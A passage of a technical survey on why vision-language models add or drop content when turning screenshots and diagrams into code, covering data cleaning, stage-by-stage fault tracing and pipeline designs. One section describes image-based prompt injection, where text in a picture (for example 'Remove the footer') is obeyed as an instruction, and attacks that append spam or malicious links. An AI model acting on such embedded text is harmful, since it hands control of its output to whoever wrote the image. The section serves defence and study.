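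They also asked for each caption with five different prompts. On average, only about 30% of the invented objects appeared in just one of the five responses, and the rest recurred. This supports the earlier warning that agreement between runs is weak evidence that something is real. If the finding carries over to image-to-code, a request for "a complete landing page" from a sparse screenshot is more likely to make the model fill the gaps than a request for only the visible elements, which limits what it should include.

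### Code for things the screenshot hides

Models learn to write code from images by training on pairs of a picture and the code that produced it. Raw web pages make poor pairs because much of their code has no visible effect in the screenshot. This code may include comments, tracking scripts, a dialog box that opens only after a click, or a footer below the edge of the picture. Training rewards the model for predicting this code along with the rest.

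The usual training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose that 30% of the training pages with a login form also contain a hidden dialog for resetting the password. A perfectly trained model would then write such a dialog in about 30% of the outputs sampled for screenshots with a login form. The dialog is unsupported content because the screenshot doesn't show it, even though the model has correctly learned how often it occurs in the training data.

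Dataset builders have known about this problem for some time. *Unlocking the conversion of Web Screenshots into HTML Code* (2024) argues that comments, scripts and embedded data make it harder for a model to learn how a screenshot relates to its code. The paper therefore introduces WebSight, a set of 2 million synthetic pages with short, clean code. Synthetic pages avoid most hidden content but look simpler than real ones. By one count, they average 19 tags, compared with 158 for the real pages in Design2Code. If the synthetic pages are also alike, they encourage the template shortcut described earlier.

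Cleaning real pages is the alternative. The most detailed procedure comes from Gui, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *WebCode2M*, who built 2.56 million pairs from a public crawl of the web. Their program removes:

- comments, metadata and scripts;
- elements that are hidden, have no size or lie outside the display area;
- style rules that have no effect on the page;
- every attribute of an element except six, which cover its class, identifier, width, height, style and source file.

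The program takes the screenshot after the cleaning, so the picture matches the code the model will learn from, including any damage the cleaning has done. The resulting pages average 5,366 tokens, compared with 31,216 in Design2Code, but have slightly more tags, which suggests that most of the bulk in raw pages does not describe separate elements. However, the comparison exaggerates the effect of the cleaning, because Gui and colleagues had already discarded very long pages.

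Mismatches also arise when a page fails to load properly, because the code refers to pictures missing from the screenshot. The team trained a classifier on 10,000 hand-scored screenshots to remove pages that looked incomplete or badly laid out, and it rejected 52.5% of the collection. Since the classifier judges general appearance, a page that looks good overall but lacks one image could still pass.

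Deciding whether an element is visible takes more than one check. *Enhancing Vision-Language Pre-training with Rich Supervisions* (2024) describes a program that walked through the structure of each page and picked up words that other elements covered. Its developers added checks of each element's visibility setting and position on the page. For *UIPro*, a model that operates graphical interfaces, the developers also checked the pixels, measuring colour variation to find blank elements and running text recognition to find invisible ones. According to *UIPro* (2025), as many as 29.0% of the elements in one existing data source were faulty.

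*BigDocs* (2024), a collection that includes 11,000 pairs of screenshots and HTML, crops each screenshot to the visible part of the page. Cropping makes the picture clearer, but it helps with grounding only if the code is cut at the same point. Otherwise, the model learns to write code for parts of the page that the image does not show.

*UIPro* found that faulty elements in the training data harmed its model, but that model was trained to understand and operate interfaces, not to write code. A comparable test for code would train one model on cleaned pages and another on the same pages with the hidden elements left in, then count the unsupported elements each one writes. Training on rendered comparisons instead changes the incentive, because code that never appears on the page earns no reward, though it isn't penalized either.

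Cleaning can't and shouldn't remove everything that the picture doesn't show. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* that a screenshot shows a page's visible elements, such as buttons and text, but not the containers that hold them together. The model has to supply those containers, and different arrangements can produce the same picture. They also note that models that go straight from pixels to code tend to flatten or invent this structure. The picture provides some support for a container that reproduces the visible layout, but none for a hidden dialog.

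Cleaning the training data too heavily causes omissions instead. The six attributes that *WebCode2M* keeps do not include link addresses or the text descriptions that screen readers use for images. A model trained only on such data would learn to leave these out, and the rendered page would look the same without them.

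## Finding the stage at which unsupported content enters

Each of these causes can act at more than one point in a multi-stage system. A model may misread the screenshot, plan a section that the screenshot doesn't have, or depart from a correct plan when it writes the code. The finished page can look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. If the system saved its intermediate outputs (the description, layout tree, plan or draft code), a developer can trace the fault back through them.

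### Comparing each output with the one before it

Suppose that a generated page has a newsletter sign-up box and the screenshot has none. The developer starts from the rendered page and moves back one step at a time:

1. Rendering and code: if the code doesn't contain the box, something added it when the page ran, such as an external script.
2. Code and plan: if the code contains the box but the plan doesn't, the model added it while writing the code.
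3. Plan and description: if the plan contains the box but the description doesn't, the model added it while planning.
4. Description and picture: if the description already mentions the box, the model invented it when it read the picture.

To find where an omission occurred, the developer instead looks for the last output that still contains the missing element, since the next step dropped it.

To confirm which stage introduced the error, the developer can correct the first faulty output by hand and rerun only the later stages, preferably several times because the output varies. If the box is gone, the diagnosis was right. If it comes back, a later stage also tends to add it, which is plausible when the same model runs every stage and is biased toward adding such a box to every page.

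This method only works if the system saves the prompt and every output exactly as the model wrote it, before any automatic repair. If a model goes straight from image to code, there is no intermediate output to compare with the code. A description requested afterwards is a new output and may differ from what the model relied on. Even a reasoning trace written before the code records the computation incompletely, so the method finds where a fault first becomes visible, though its cause may lie earlier.

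Zhang and colleagues divide image-to-code into six stages, from encoding the pixels to verifying the rendered result, and argue that a failure can usually be traced to one of them. For example, they attribute the right components in the wrong places to layout reasoning, and a page that looks right but behaves wrongly to verification. These are reasonable first guesses, but the finished page alone is not enough to confirm them. Misplaced components may come from wrong coordinates at the recognition stage, and verification can only miss a fault introduced at an earlier stage.

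### Understanding errors and planning errors

In *ScreenCoder*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe two recurring failures of VLMs that turn screenshots into web pages. In an understanding error, the model misses or misclassifies a component, for example by omitting a sidebar or getting the text of a button wrong. In a planning error, it puts a component in the wrong place, for example a header below the content. They don't report how common either failure is.

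Their system, ScreenCoder, splits the work into three stages, and each leaves something to inspect:

| Stage | Output | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Labelled boxes for the header, sidebar, navigation and main content | Draw the boxes on the screenshot |
| Planning | A layout tree | Compare its order and nesting with the boxes |
| Generation | HTML and CSS for each component | Compare the code with its branch of the tree |

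The detection stage has a rule that can add unsupported content. Jiang and colleagues call this stage grounding, using the term more narrowly than it is used here. If the VLM doesn't find a required component, the program guesses based on typical positions. For example, it may treat a wide, short box near the top of the page as the header or navigation bar. This helps when the VLM missed a real header, but on a page without one, the program adds a header that neither the image nor the VLM supplied. Guessed and detected boxes look the same in the saved output unless the program marks the guesses.

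The boxes also carry too little detail to locate every understanding error. They record the header's position but not the text on its buttons. If the model misreads a button label, the error first appears in the code, and tracing it would wrongly point to the generation stage. The generation stage also works from the screenshot, so it can make its own reading errors. In general, a trace can only locate errors in what the intermediate outputs record.

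ScreenCoder uses Qwen2.5-VL, and Jiang and colleagues compared it with that model given only a simple instruction. Across 3,000 pages, the position score for matched elements rose from 0.693 to 0.840, while the text score rose only from 0.919 to 0.946. One would expect this if an explicit layout stage mainly prevents planning errors. However, the researchers did not test the system with individual stages removed, so the gain can't confidently be attributed to planning.

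### Eleven kinds of fault in UML diagrams

The most detailed evidence on where faults enter comes from a task without images. In *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues, October 2026), language models were given written software requirements and had to produce UML class diagrams, which show a program's classes, their attributes and operations, and the relationships between them. The models wrote the diagrams in PlantUML, a text notation that a program renders as a drawing. The study supplies a method for tracing faults in image-to-code generation, but because its input was text, it does not measure how often they occur there.

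The researchers looked for faults in three places: between the requirements and the reasoning trace, within the trace, and between the trace and the code. For the first, they applied an evidence rule, under which an explicit passage in the requirements must justify every element that the model commits to. They arrived at eleven sub-types:

| Place | Sub-type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements to reasoning | Unsupported entity | Adds a supplier and a restocking order to a film shop whose description mentions neither |
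| | Unsupported relation | Makes a system an integral part of a project, though the text says only that the project produces it |
| | Over-specific detail | Turns "new patient information" into a date of birth and a gender, with data types |
| | Missed requirement | Leaves out columns, though the text says that tables have rows and columns |
| Within the reasoning | Speculative branch | Changes its mind several times about a factory class, without evidence |
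| | Goal drift | Turns its attention to the look of the diagram |
| | Tool misuse | Intends one type of relationship but uses the symbol for another |
| Reasoning to code | Dropped step | Plans an account number, then leaves it out |
| | Fabricated code | Adds a link between factory and machine that the plan lacks |
| | Contradiction | Plans many order lines per product type, then allows only one |
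| | Structural mismatch | Plans a separate class for stock items, then folds it into the film class |

The evidence rule is strict. It excludes a supplier from the film shop example, although a human designer might well add one because the shop's description says that it orders films that are unavailable. An equivalent rule for pictures would require a visible region for every element in the description, except a page's invisible containers.

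The main sample was 60 traces from DeepSeek-R1, which worked through 20 exercises at three levels of randomness. The traces averaged about 4,800 tokens. Two researchers annotated 20 of them together to develop the categories. One researcher and a master's student then annotated the other 40 separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

Before that discussion, the two annotators' agreement (as an F1 score) was 94.0% for faults between trace and code, 79.8% for faults between requirements and trace, and 61.9% for faults within the trace. These scores imply that both annotators marked 142 of the 160 faults between trace and code that either had found, 71 of the 107 between requirements and trace, and only 52 of the 116 within the trace. Comparing two texts is evidently much more reliable than judging whether a chain of reasoning is sound. This favours the step-by-step comparisons described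 above over asking a reviewer whether the model's reasoning looks sensible.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked the faults in DeepSeek-R1's traces for a larger sample of 120 descriptions, and GPT-4o confirmed or rejected each one. Their results had 82.9% agreement with a researcher's annotation of 30 traces, about the same as the agreement between the two human annotators. The team also annotated by hand 20 traces from a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the original exercises.

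The upper part of the table gives the published shares of all faults. The lower part gives faults per trace, calculated from the published averages and counts.

| | DeepSeek-R1, 60 traces | DeepSeek-R1, 120 traces | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 20 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated by | people | two models | people |
| Requirements to reasoning | 30.9% | 37.0% | 56.7% |
| Within the reasoning | 20.9% | 21.3% | 37.5% |
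| Reasoning to code | 48.2% | 41.7% | 5.8% |
| *Derived, faults per trace:* | | | |
| Requirements to reasoning | 2.2 | | 3.0 |
| Within the reasoning | 1.5 | | 2.0 |
| Reasoning to code | 3.4 | | 0.3 |

The share of faults that arose between requirements and reasoning almost doubled in the newer model, mostly because code faults nearly disappeared. The six remaining code faults were all contradictions, in which the code reversed the numbers at the two ends of a relationship. The count of faults between requirements and reasoning rose less, from 2.2 to 3.0 per trace, and with 20 traces at a single level of randomness, that increase may be due to chance.

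If image-to-code follows the same course, the code from newer models will mostly match their plans, and the first thing to compare will be the picture and the description. This is a guess based on two models in one family.

Longer reasoning traces had neither more nor fewer faults overall. Traces for more complex requirements had somewhat fewer faults (a rank correlation of −0.33). The complexity score is a weighted sum of sentence and word counts, so a high score mostly means a longer description. Rahmanian and colleagues suggest that such descriptions may leave less to guess. The p-value of 0.011 overstates the certainty of this correlation, because the 60 traces came from only 20 descriptions.

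The study also reports a recurring pattern called prompt echoing, in which the model repeats a passage of the requirements word for word, then wrongly treats it as support for a decision. In one trace, the model quoted a sentence about work products being used throughout a project and concluded that they were integral parts of the project. A program could flag such passages by searching the trace for text from the prompt, but the study did not measure how often a quotation comes before a sound decision, so the number of false alarms is unknown. In a similar image-to-code error, the model would correctly note a contact form in its trace, then list fields that aren't visible in the image.

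### Constraints in the prompt, and review afterwards

The researchers next tested whether prompts based on the list of faults could improve the diagrams. They used 13 new cases with expert solutions and three models from the Qwen3 family, one of them trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The control prompt only told the model that it was a helpful assistant that creates UML class diagrams. The second prompt targeted the first two places by requiring the model to justify each class with a quotation, state the numbers in a relationship only where the text supported them, and reread the requirements before finishing. The third prompt also had the model check its finished code against its own reasoning trace and look for the four kinds of code fault.

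| Mean F1 against the expert diagrams | Control prompt | Constraints | Constraints and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 78.8% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.5% | 89.9% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.6% | 86.1% | 86.9% |

The constraints raised F1 by 4.0 points on average. The later review lowered the score for two models and raised it for one.

The gain from the constraints is probably real but hard to interpret. Three of the six comparisons with the control prompt remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. However, the control prompt was so bare that any longer, more careful instruction might have helped. F1 also penalizes both unsupported elements and omissions, so the result doesn't show which became rarer.

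The review probably did poorly because making the code agree with the trace doesn't help if the trace is wrong, as Rahmanian and colleagues suggest. The review can even do harm, for instance by deleting a correct relationship that is in the code but missing from the trace. It's also possible that these three models, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, made few code faults to begin with, but the study didn't count theirs. The result applies to a review that treats the model's own plan as the standard, and a review against the original input might do better.

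### When code is the intermediate output

Some systems write code only as a step towards an answer. In *Visual Programmability*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer questions about charts by first redrawing each chart in Python, with all its data in a table. On one scientific chart, the model wrote a table that did not match the picture, reasoned faithfully from it, and answered 8 instead of 26. They call this numerical hallucination.

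Every step after the first was sound. The code ran and the answer followed from the table, so only comparing the table with the picture could reveal the error. The researchers made that comparison easy by running the model's code and showing the resulting chart beside the original.

To measure how well the approach carries over to difficult charts, they also fine-tuned the model on about 4,800 tidy charts from a set called ChartX, then tested it on 500 charts from ChartX and 500 from CharXiv, a set of more difficult figures from scientific papers. When the model wrote code first, it answered 71.6% of the ChartX questions correctly but only 18.4% of the CharXiv ones. With the same training but reasoning in words, it scored 69.8% on ChartX and 37.2% on CharXiv, about twice the CharXiv score with code. The paper says that numerical hallucination was often the reason for the lower score, but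 it doesn't count the cases.

Code did less harm when the researchers trained the model on ChartX with reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning. The code version then scored 37.0% on CharXiv, close to the 39.4% for reasoning in words. Much of the collapse therefore seems to come from training a model to imitate one way of working on easy charts.

In a further analysis on ChartX, Tang and colleagues scored each extracted table from 0 to 1, with 70% of the score for correct values, 20% for matching columns and 10% for the right number of rows. Final answers were correct in 85.6% of cases when the table scored above 0.8, in 60.5% when it scored between 0.6 and 0.8, and in 48.4% when it scored lower. Part of this difference may be due to difficult charts, which lead to both poor tables and wrong answers. Almost half of the answers based on the lowest-scoring tables were still correct, perhaps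 because a question such as which bar is tallest can be answered correctly even when many values are wrong. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the table is fit for another use, such as redrawing the chart.

### Lists that fail to parse

A malformed intermediate output is easier to notice than a wrong one, but repairing it can hide the fault. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that looks for the rule that separates two groups of images. A VLM first lists the objects, properties and actions it detects. A search program then combines these into a logical rule, such as "contains a round object".

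Some of the lists were not valid code. Kimi-VL produced invalid lists for about 13% of the images in COCOLogic, a set of everyday photographs, and 27% of its action lists for another set, Bongard-RWR, were invalid. The two InternVL3 models almost never had this problem. Usually, the model got stuck in a repetition loop and never closed the list.

The system repairs such lists automatically, but the researchers warn that the repaired content is often less informative and may contain hallucinations. The search program cannot distinguish a repaired list from a normal one. The failures may have lowered Kimi-VL's accuracy on COCOLogic, which fell from 77.9% with ordinary prompting to 70.1% with the lists, while three of the other four models improved. A pipeline that repairs its intermediate outputs should therefore keep the original and record the repair.

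Omissions in the lists were harder to spot. In tests on synthetic scenes, InternVL3-8B seldom recorded the size of objects, although "small" and "large" were among the properties it could choose. After the researchers added functions that asked about size directly, InternVL3-14B's score on these scenes rose from an average of 73.3% to 96%. The model could evidently judge size when asked, so it lost the information when it wrote the list.

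The same test works for a web page. If a generated page lacks a search box, the developer can ask the model whether the screenshot has one. A correct "yes" suggests that the model can detect the box and that a later step dropped it. The developer should also ask about an element that isn't in the screenshot, because answering "yes" to both questions isn't evidence that the model can detect the box.

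### How small error rates add up

A system with several stages can have a low error rate at each stage and still produce few clean pages. Suppose that a page has 30 elements and passes through three stages, such as description, planning and coding. Each stage corrupts each element with a probability of 2%, independently of everything else. An element must survive three times, and all 30 elements must survive:

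probability that one element stays correct = 0.98³ ≈ 94.1%

probability that the whole page stays correct = 0.941³⁰ = 0.98⁹⁰ ≈ 16%

The average page would have fewer than two faulty elements, but only about one page in six would have none. Making one stage perfect would raise the share of error-free pages to about 30%. Halving the error rate at all three stages would raise it to about 40%. For 90% of pages to be error-free, each stage would need an error rate of about 0.12% per element.

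These figures depend heavily on the assumption that faults are independent, which is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues describe the losses of an image encoder as "systematic rather than random", since it tends to blur the small, aligned, repeated elements that make up interfaces. Faults should therefore cluster on dense pages. Earlier faults also carry over into later stages. A component that the detector misses will normally be absent from the code, and a wrong data table leads to a wrong answer even if the reasoning is correct. If one model performs all the stages, its learned biases may cause the same mistake in each of them.

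The result can be very different if errors cluster on certain pages. Suppose that the average error rate is still 2%, but one page in five is difficult and has a rate of 10% at every stage, while the rest have no errors. Then 80% of pages are clean, and a typical difficult page has about eight faulty elements. Both calculations start from the same average, so a developer can't predict the share of clean pages from error rates per element and has to count them on real pages. If the planning stage correctly follows a wrong description, the inherited faults shouldn't count toward its error rate, which should include only the faults that it added.

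### Material from other inputs

Unsupported content can also come from other material in the request, such as other pages of the same site or an example of the code style the developer wants. *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested this kind of contamination with 500 pairs of images. The models favoured the correct caption when given a single image, but became more likely to choose a caption that merged the two images when given both. The effect persisted in larger models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, though its strength varied.

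Text can interfere in a similar way. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) paired images with captions that contradicted them and asked models to report what one of the two contained. Almost all the models were less accurate than when they received only the image or only the caption. An outdated description of a page, sent with a new screenshot, could have the same effect.

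A developer can fairly easily check whether unsupported text came from inputs other than the target picture. The developer searches those inputs for the text, then repeats the request with only the picture. If the text disappears, it probably came from the other inputs. If it stays, the model's prior is a more likely source.

A model can also copy details from elsewhere in the same picture. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows cases in which a model gave an object its neighbour's attribute, but answered correctly when it saw a crop around the right object. So if a product card has the wrong price, it's worth checking the cards beside it for that price. If the price appears nowhere in the picture, the model invented it, and a crop may not help. Even for copied attributes, cropping reduced errors in only some of the open models in the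 study, and showed no clear benefit for the others or for the commercial models.

### Instructions inside the picture

A screenshot or scanned page may contain text that the model treats as an instruction. This is called prompt injection, and it is a security problem as well as a source of unsupported content. In *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), models given photographs with instructions written on them often ignored the rest of the picture and followed the instructions. Success rates for the twelve instructions ranged from 73% to 100%. *Repeat-After-Me* (September 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were still vulnerable.

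A model that writes code from an image should treat any text in the image as words to reproduce, even when they read as an instruction. If a screenshot contains the sentence "Remove the footer", the correct page displays that sentence and keeps its footer. Saved outputs from the description and planning stages help locate the error. If the description correctly quotes the sentence as text on the page but the plan leaves out the footer, the model began to follow the instruction during planning.

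Comparing the model's answers for two versions of the image gives stronger evidence. *AVERT* (2026) tests a defence against such attacks using four open models. It uses this comparison to score attacks that append spam or a malicious link to an answer. An attack counts as successful only if the added content appears in the answer for the altered image and not in the answer for the clean original. A developer without a clean original can cover the suspicious text and run the request again. The covered words should disappear from the new page, but if anything else changes consistently over several runs, the model was probably acting on the text as well as copying it.

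## Designing intermediate outputs that limit guessing

A trace reveals an unsupported element only after the model has written it. A developer can also design the intermediate outputs so that the model has less to guess, for example by splitting the picture into parts that are easier to read, supplying facts from a design file, making the model label its guesses, or checking the description before any code is written. An output format with no room for "unknown" can itself lead the model to guess.

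### Splitting the picture

Work on splitting screenshots for VLMs began in 2024, when GPT-4o was new. In *Divide-and-Conquer*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) first studied that model's errors by having it rebuild 12 well-known sites from screenshots. Two graduate students then looked for each of the 1,699 original elements in the results. GPT-4o omitted 85.3% of them, misplaced 12.7%, and distorted the shape, size or colour of 2.6%. It reproduced only 40 correctly. Because the students checked only for original elements, the study could not count anything GPT-4o had invented.

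The researchers then cropped the screenshots to the omitted elements, and GPT-4o wrote code for them successfully. It could evidently read these elements, although in practice no one knows in advance which ones the model will omit. Cropping helped much less with distorted and misplaced elements, whose similarity to the originals rose from 73.7% to 76.0% as measured by CLIP, a model that compares the overall content of two pictures.

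The resulting system, DCGen, automates the cropping:

1. The program converts the screenshot to greyscale and looks for horizontal bands, 50 pixels high, with almost no variation in brightness.
2. It cuts at the edge of a band if the brightness there changes sharply across more than 90% of the width. The same test with a band one pixel high finds drawn lines.
3. It cuts each piece vertically in the same way. It could go on alternating, but the published settings stop after two levels.
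4. The VLM writes HTML and CSS for each of the smallest pieces.
5. The VLM receives the picture of a larger piece with the code for its parts, and combines them. This continues up to the whole page.

The code for each piece is an intermediate output that a developer can inspect. In one published failure, the model correctly placed some paragraphs side by side in the code for a piece, then stacked them vertically during assembly. A second version of DCGen leaves most of the assembly to a program, which puts the pieces on a grid at their recorded positions. The model only makes final adjustments. This reduces the cost from about three times to about twice that of a direct request.

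Wan and colleagues compared DCGen on 111 pages with three simpler prompts, which instructed the model to write the code directly, to think step by step, or to revise its own code. The table gives the CLIP similarity of the rendered pages to the originals.

| | Best simpler prompt | DCGen | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73.7 | 77.6 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 77.9 | 81.7 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 85.6 | 1.7 |
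| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.7 | 87.4 | 0.7 |

Models that did better without splitting the screenshot gained less from splitting it. The often-quoted gains of 8 points in visual similarity and 15 in code similarity apply only to screenshots of 15 to 20 million pixels, and the paper's abstract swaps the two figures. For screenshots of 5 to 10 million pixels, the visual gain was 0.5 points. The cuts matched the real page elements worst in the size range with the largest gains, so the benefit seems to come more from smaller images than from well-placed cuts.

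Block match is the measure most relevant to unsupported content, since it penalizes both missing and invented blocks. GPT-4o scored 76.1% with the direct prompt, 81.4% when it revised its own code, and 81.7% with DCGen, which splits the page. Revising the code for the whole page therefore did almost as well on this measure as splitting the page.

### What a fragment loses

Crude page splitting can harm a newer model's results. Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested several methods with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 150 complex pages from 40 websites. Their system, *ComUICoder*, splits pages by meaning. The VLM identifies coherent blocks, such as a navigation bar or a product card, and a conventional detector corrects their edges.

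| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Direct prompt | DCGen | ComUICoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block match | 0.852 | 0.830 | 0.930 |
| Text | 0.840 | 0.822 | 0.922 |
| Position | 0.742 | 0.727 | 0.817 |
| Colour | 0.553 | 0.739 | 0.833 |
| Repetitive lines of code | 22.8% | 48.5% | 2.1% |

DCGen improved the colours but was slightly worse than the direct prompt at reproducing blocks, text and positions. Xiao and colleagues attribute such problems to over-segmentation. DCGen cut the pages into 3,691 pieces, whereas annotators had marked 2,055 meaningful blocks. Cutting removes context, such as the fact that a strip belongs to a footer or that a card shares its style with its neighbours, which probably explains some of the repetitive code. Isolation might also help, because a model can't copy the width of neighbouring cards it can't see, but nobody seems to have tested this.

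Forty-four of DCGen's image crops were blank. Asking a model to write code for a blank crop is effectively the same as the blank-image test, and carries the same risk that the model will invent content. A program should detect blank crops and skip them before they reach the model.

ComUICoder also reuses components and corrects its own output, so the table doesn't show how much the splitting contributes. In a separate comparison, with the correction stage on in both runs, splitting by meaning raised block match from 0.792 to 0.861. Splitting can therefore still help a strong model from 2025 if the pieces are meaningful units. Even then, the model can make errors within a piece, as it did within the tiles of a long chart.

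### Supplying facts from the design file

A screenshot doesn't show every detail the code needs, such as the file name of a logo, so a model has to guess some of them. Many pages start as design files that record these details. *PSD2Code* (Chen and Chen, 2025) describes a system that reads these details from PSD files, Photoshop's layered image format.

The program first removes hidden, nearly transparent and very small layers, because the VLM might otherwise write code for things that the screenshot doesn't show. It classifies each remaining layer as a container, text or image, and records its position. It also lists the project's image files with their true dimensions. The VLM receives this information with the screenshot. It must take positions from the design file and sizes from the image files, and it may turn only text layers into text.

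Chen and Chen collected 100 designs, mainly for mobile event and landing pages, and kept 15 for testing. They measured visual similarity with SSIM, which compares the structure, brightness and contrast of two images and gives 1 for a perfect match. PSD2Code with GPT-4o scored 0.878. CodeFun, a commercial tool that also works from design files, scored 0.691. GPT-4o with only a screenshot and a one-sentence prompt scored 0.623, and the older neural network pix2code scored 0.587. On CodeBLEU, which compares the code with a reference version, CodeFun scored slightly higher than PSD2Code, 0.691 to 0.683.

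The size of the visual gain is doubtful. CodeFun has the same score, 0.691, on three measures, and each of the other two baselines has identical scores on two measures, which suggests an error in the table. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4o without the design data has an SSIM of 0.304 or 0.423. The simple baseline also lacked the list of image files, a serious handicap on pages made up mostly of pictures. When the researchers removed parts of their system, simplifying the prompt lowered SSIM more than removing the design data did (to 0.384, against 0.423). None of their measures counts invented elements.

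A larger and more careful comparison comes from Gui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Figma2Code*, who used 213 designs from Figma, a popular design tool. They gave the model ERNIE 4.5 the screenshot, the design data, or both:

| | Screenshot | Design data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual similarity | 0.565 | 0.680 | 0.692 |
| Pixel error (lower is better) | 0.220 | 0.210 | 0.223 |
| Absolute positioning | 0.01% | 5.01% | 2.83% |
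| Hard-coded style values | 0% | 6.09% | 2.06% |

The design data improved the overall appearance considerably but hardly changed the pixel error. The image files and the styles, such as colours, contributed most. Removing the styles lowered similarity from about 0.65 to below 0.55, and removing the image files had a similar effect.

As the last two rows show, models tend to copy coordinates and sizes straight into the code, which makes a page rigid, and it may fit one screen but break on another. FigmaToCode, a plugin that converts designs with fixed templates and no VLM, had the lowest pixel error in the study, 0.121, but an absolute positioning rate of 58%. PSD2Code's prompt requires absolute positions. A design file records where a card sits on one canvas, but the model still has to decide how the card should move on a narrower screen.

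Some of the supplied facts may also be guesses. If a layer lacks a value, PSD2Code fills the field with a "safe default", and the model treats it as part of the design. The program should mark such values as guesses, as with ScreenCoder's guessed headers.

### Labelling each claim

Jo (2026), in *Secret MCP*, applies such marking to a whole design specification. Secret MCP is a program that has a model write a detailed description of a website from its screenshots, for a developer or another model to turn into code. The model has to label its claims:

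- **Measured** claims come from supplied coordinates or colour samples.
- **Observed** claims describe something directly visible, or stated in the supplied metadata, without a measurement.
- **Inferred** claims record a decision that someone has to make in order to reproduce the page.
- **Unknown** covers whatever a still picture can't reveal.

The example of the newsletter box shows how the labels work. Suppose that the screenshot shows a menu, three cards and the bottom edge of the page, but no newsletter box. The specification might contain these claims:

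| Claim | Label | What the coding step should do |
|---|---|---|
| The first card starts 840 pixels from the top | Measured | Match the position |
| The menu reads "Home", "About", "Contact" | Observed | Copy the words |
| On a phone, the cards form one column | Inferred | Build it and flag it for review |
| What a click on a card does | Unknown | Add no behaviour |
| A newsletter box follows the cards | No valid label | Leave it out |

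The newsletter box is neither measured nor observed, and it can't count as inferred because a developer can reproduce the visible page without it. If the screenshot had ended just below the cards, the correct entry would list the content further down as unknown.

The model assigns the labels itself, so it could still wrongly label the newsletter box as observed. A program can make this harder by requiring coordinates for every measured or observed claim, then cropping that region and asking a model whether the element is there. The coding step also needs a rule for unknown items, because if it has to write something for each one, it will guess in the code instead of in the specification.

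Secret MCP handles one website per request so that details from one site don't end up in another's specification. It saves each finished specification before preparing the next site's pictures, and requests that the host application add no other context. The host may add it anyway, so Jo also provides a version that starts a new process for each request.

The program shrinks each desktop screenshot to at most 1,200 pixels wide and cuts it into tiles up to 1,600 pixels high that overlap by 80 pixels. For example, a screenshot of 2,400 by 12,000 pixels becomes 1,200 by 6,000 and yields four tiles. The program records where each tile lies in both versions, so a card at height 2,000 in the smaller version is at height 4,000 in the original. An element in an overlap appears in two tiles, so the model is instructed to use the coordinates to avoid listing it twice. In this example, shrinking also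 reduces 12-pixel text to 6 pixels, and models guess more when they see less detail.

The program also measures colours, so that the model doesn't have to estimate them. It shrinks each tile to fit within 180 by 180 pixels and rounds the red, green and blue values to multiples of 17, which leaves 16³ = 4,096 possible colours. It then stores the eight most common ones with the share of the tile that each covers. The stored colours are therefore approximate. If the program rounds to the nearest multiple, the blue #1A73E8 becomes #2277EE. The list may also omit the colour of a small button. A button of 120 by 40 pixels covers 0.25% of a full tile, so a photograph in the same tile could easily fill all eight places with other colours.

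Jo's tests cover the process and the format, not visual accuracy. In a live run with two websites, the program sent two separate requests, and neither contained the other site's identifier. A stand-in program supplied the replies, so no VLM took part. Jo also found that three specifications a model had written earlier all had the 19 required sections. By a rough word count, they used the label "measured" 336 times, "observed" 178 times, "inferred" 1,580 times and "unknown" 191 times. About 69% of the labels therefore mark inferences, which readers could not identify from code alone. Jo did not check whether the labels were correct, and leaves open whether an explicit "unknown" reduces invented behaviour.

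### Checking the description before writing code

A second model can check the description against the picture while errors are still easy to fix. Bahamdan, Hedengren and colleagues (2026), in *Sketch2Simulation*, built such a check into a system that turns diagrams of chemical plants into working models for the simulator Aspen HYSYS. Gemini 3 Flash describes the diagram. A separate validation agent, also running on Gemini 3 Flash, compares the description with the diagram and reports its confidence that they agree, but doesn't edit the description.

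This agent looks at the original picture, whereas the unsuccessful review in the UML study used the model's own reasoning as the standard. The agent can therefore catch a misreading, although the same model may well misread the same detail twice. The confidence report is useful only if the controlling program acts on it, for instance by requesting a new description or stopping so that a person can check.

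The next step uses a strict format in which the model first lists the plant's units, such as pumps and vessels, and gives each one an identifier. It then lists the streams between them, and may connect a stream only to units on the first list. A web system could do the same by listing the visible components before it plans the layout. Restricting later steps to the first list prevents them from adding components, but it can't detect a component that the model invented for that list. When Qwen3-VL replaced Gemini, the system added an extra piece of equipment to one diagram.

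The system produced a working simulation for all four test diagrams, the largest of which had 14 units and 24 streams. It scored a perfect F1 on the two simpler diagrams. On the other two, its F1 for connections was 0.93 and 0.98, and the researchers attribute the 0.93 to the simulator's programming interface. They did not test the system with only the validation agent removed, so that agent's benefit is unknown. The closest experiment removed the initial description, which made the connections on the most complex diagram less accurate. This result supports writing a description first, but it provides little evidence about whether checking the description helps.

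One of the perfect scores includes a guess. The diagram of a jet fuel process omits a connection between a vessel and a reactor, but the system added it, and Bahamdan and colleagues counted it as correct. An engineer would probably want the connection there, but Jo's scheme would label it inferred. When the researchers ran the description step five times on each diagram with random sampling switched off, this connection sometimes differed between runs. Comparing runs can therefore help find claims that need the "inferred" label.

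### Formats that force an answer

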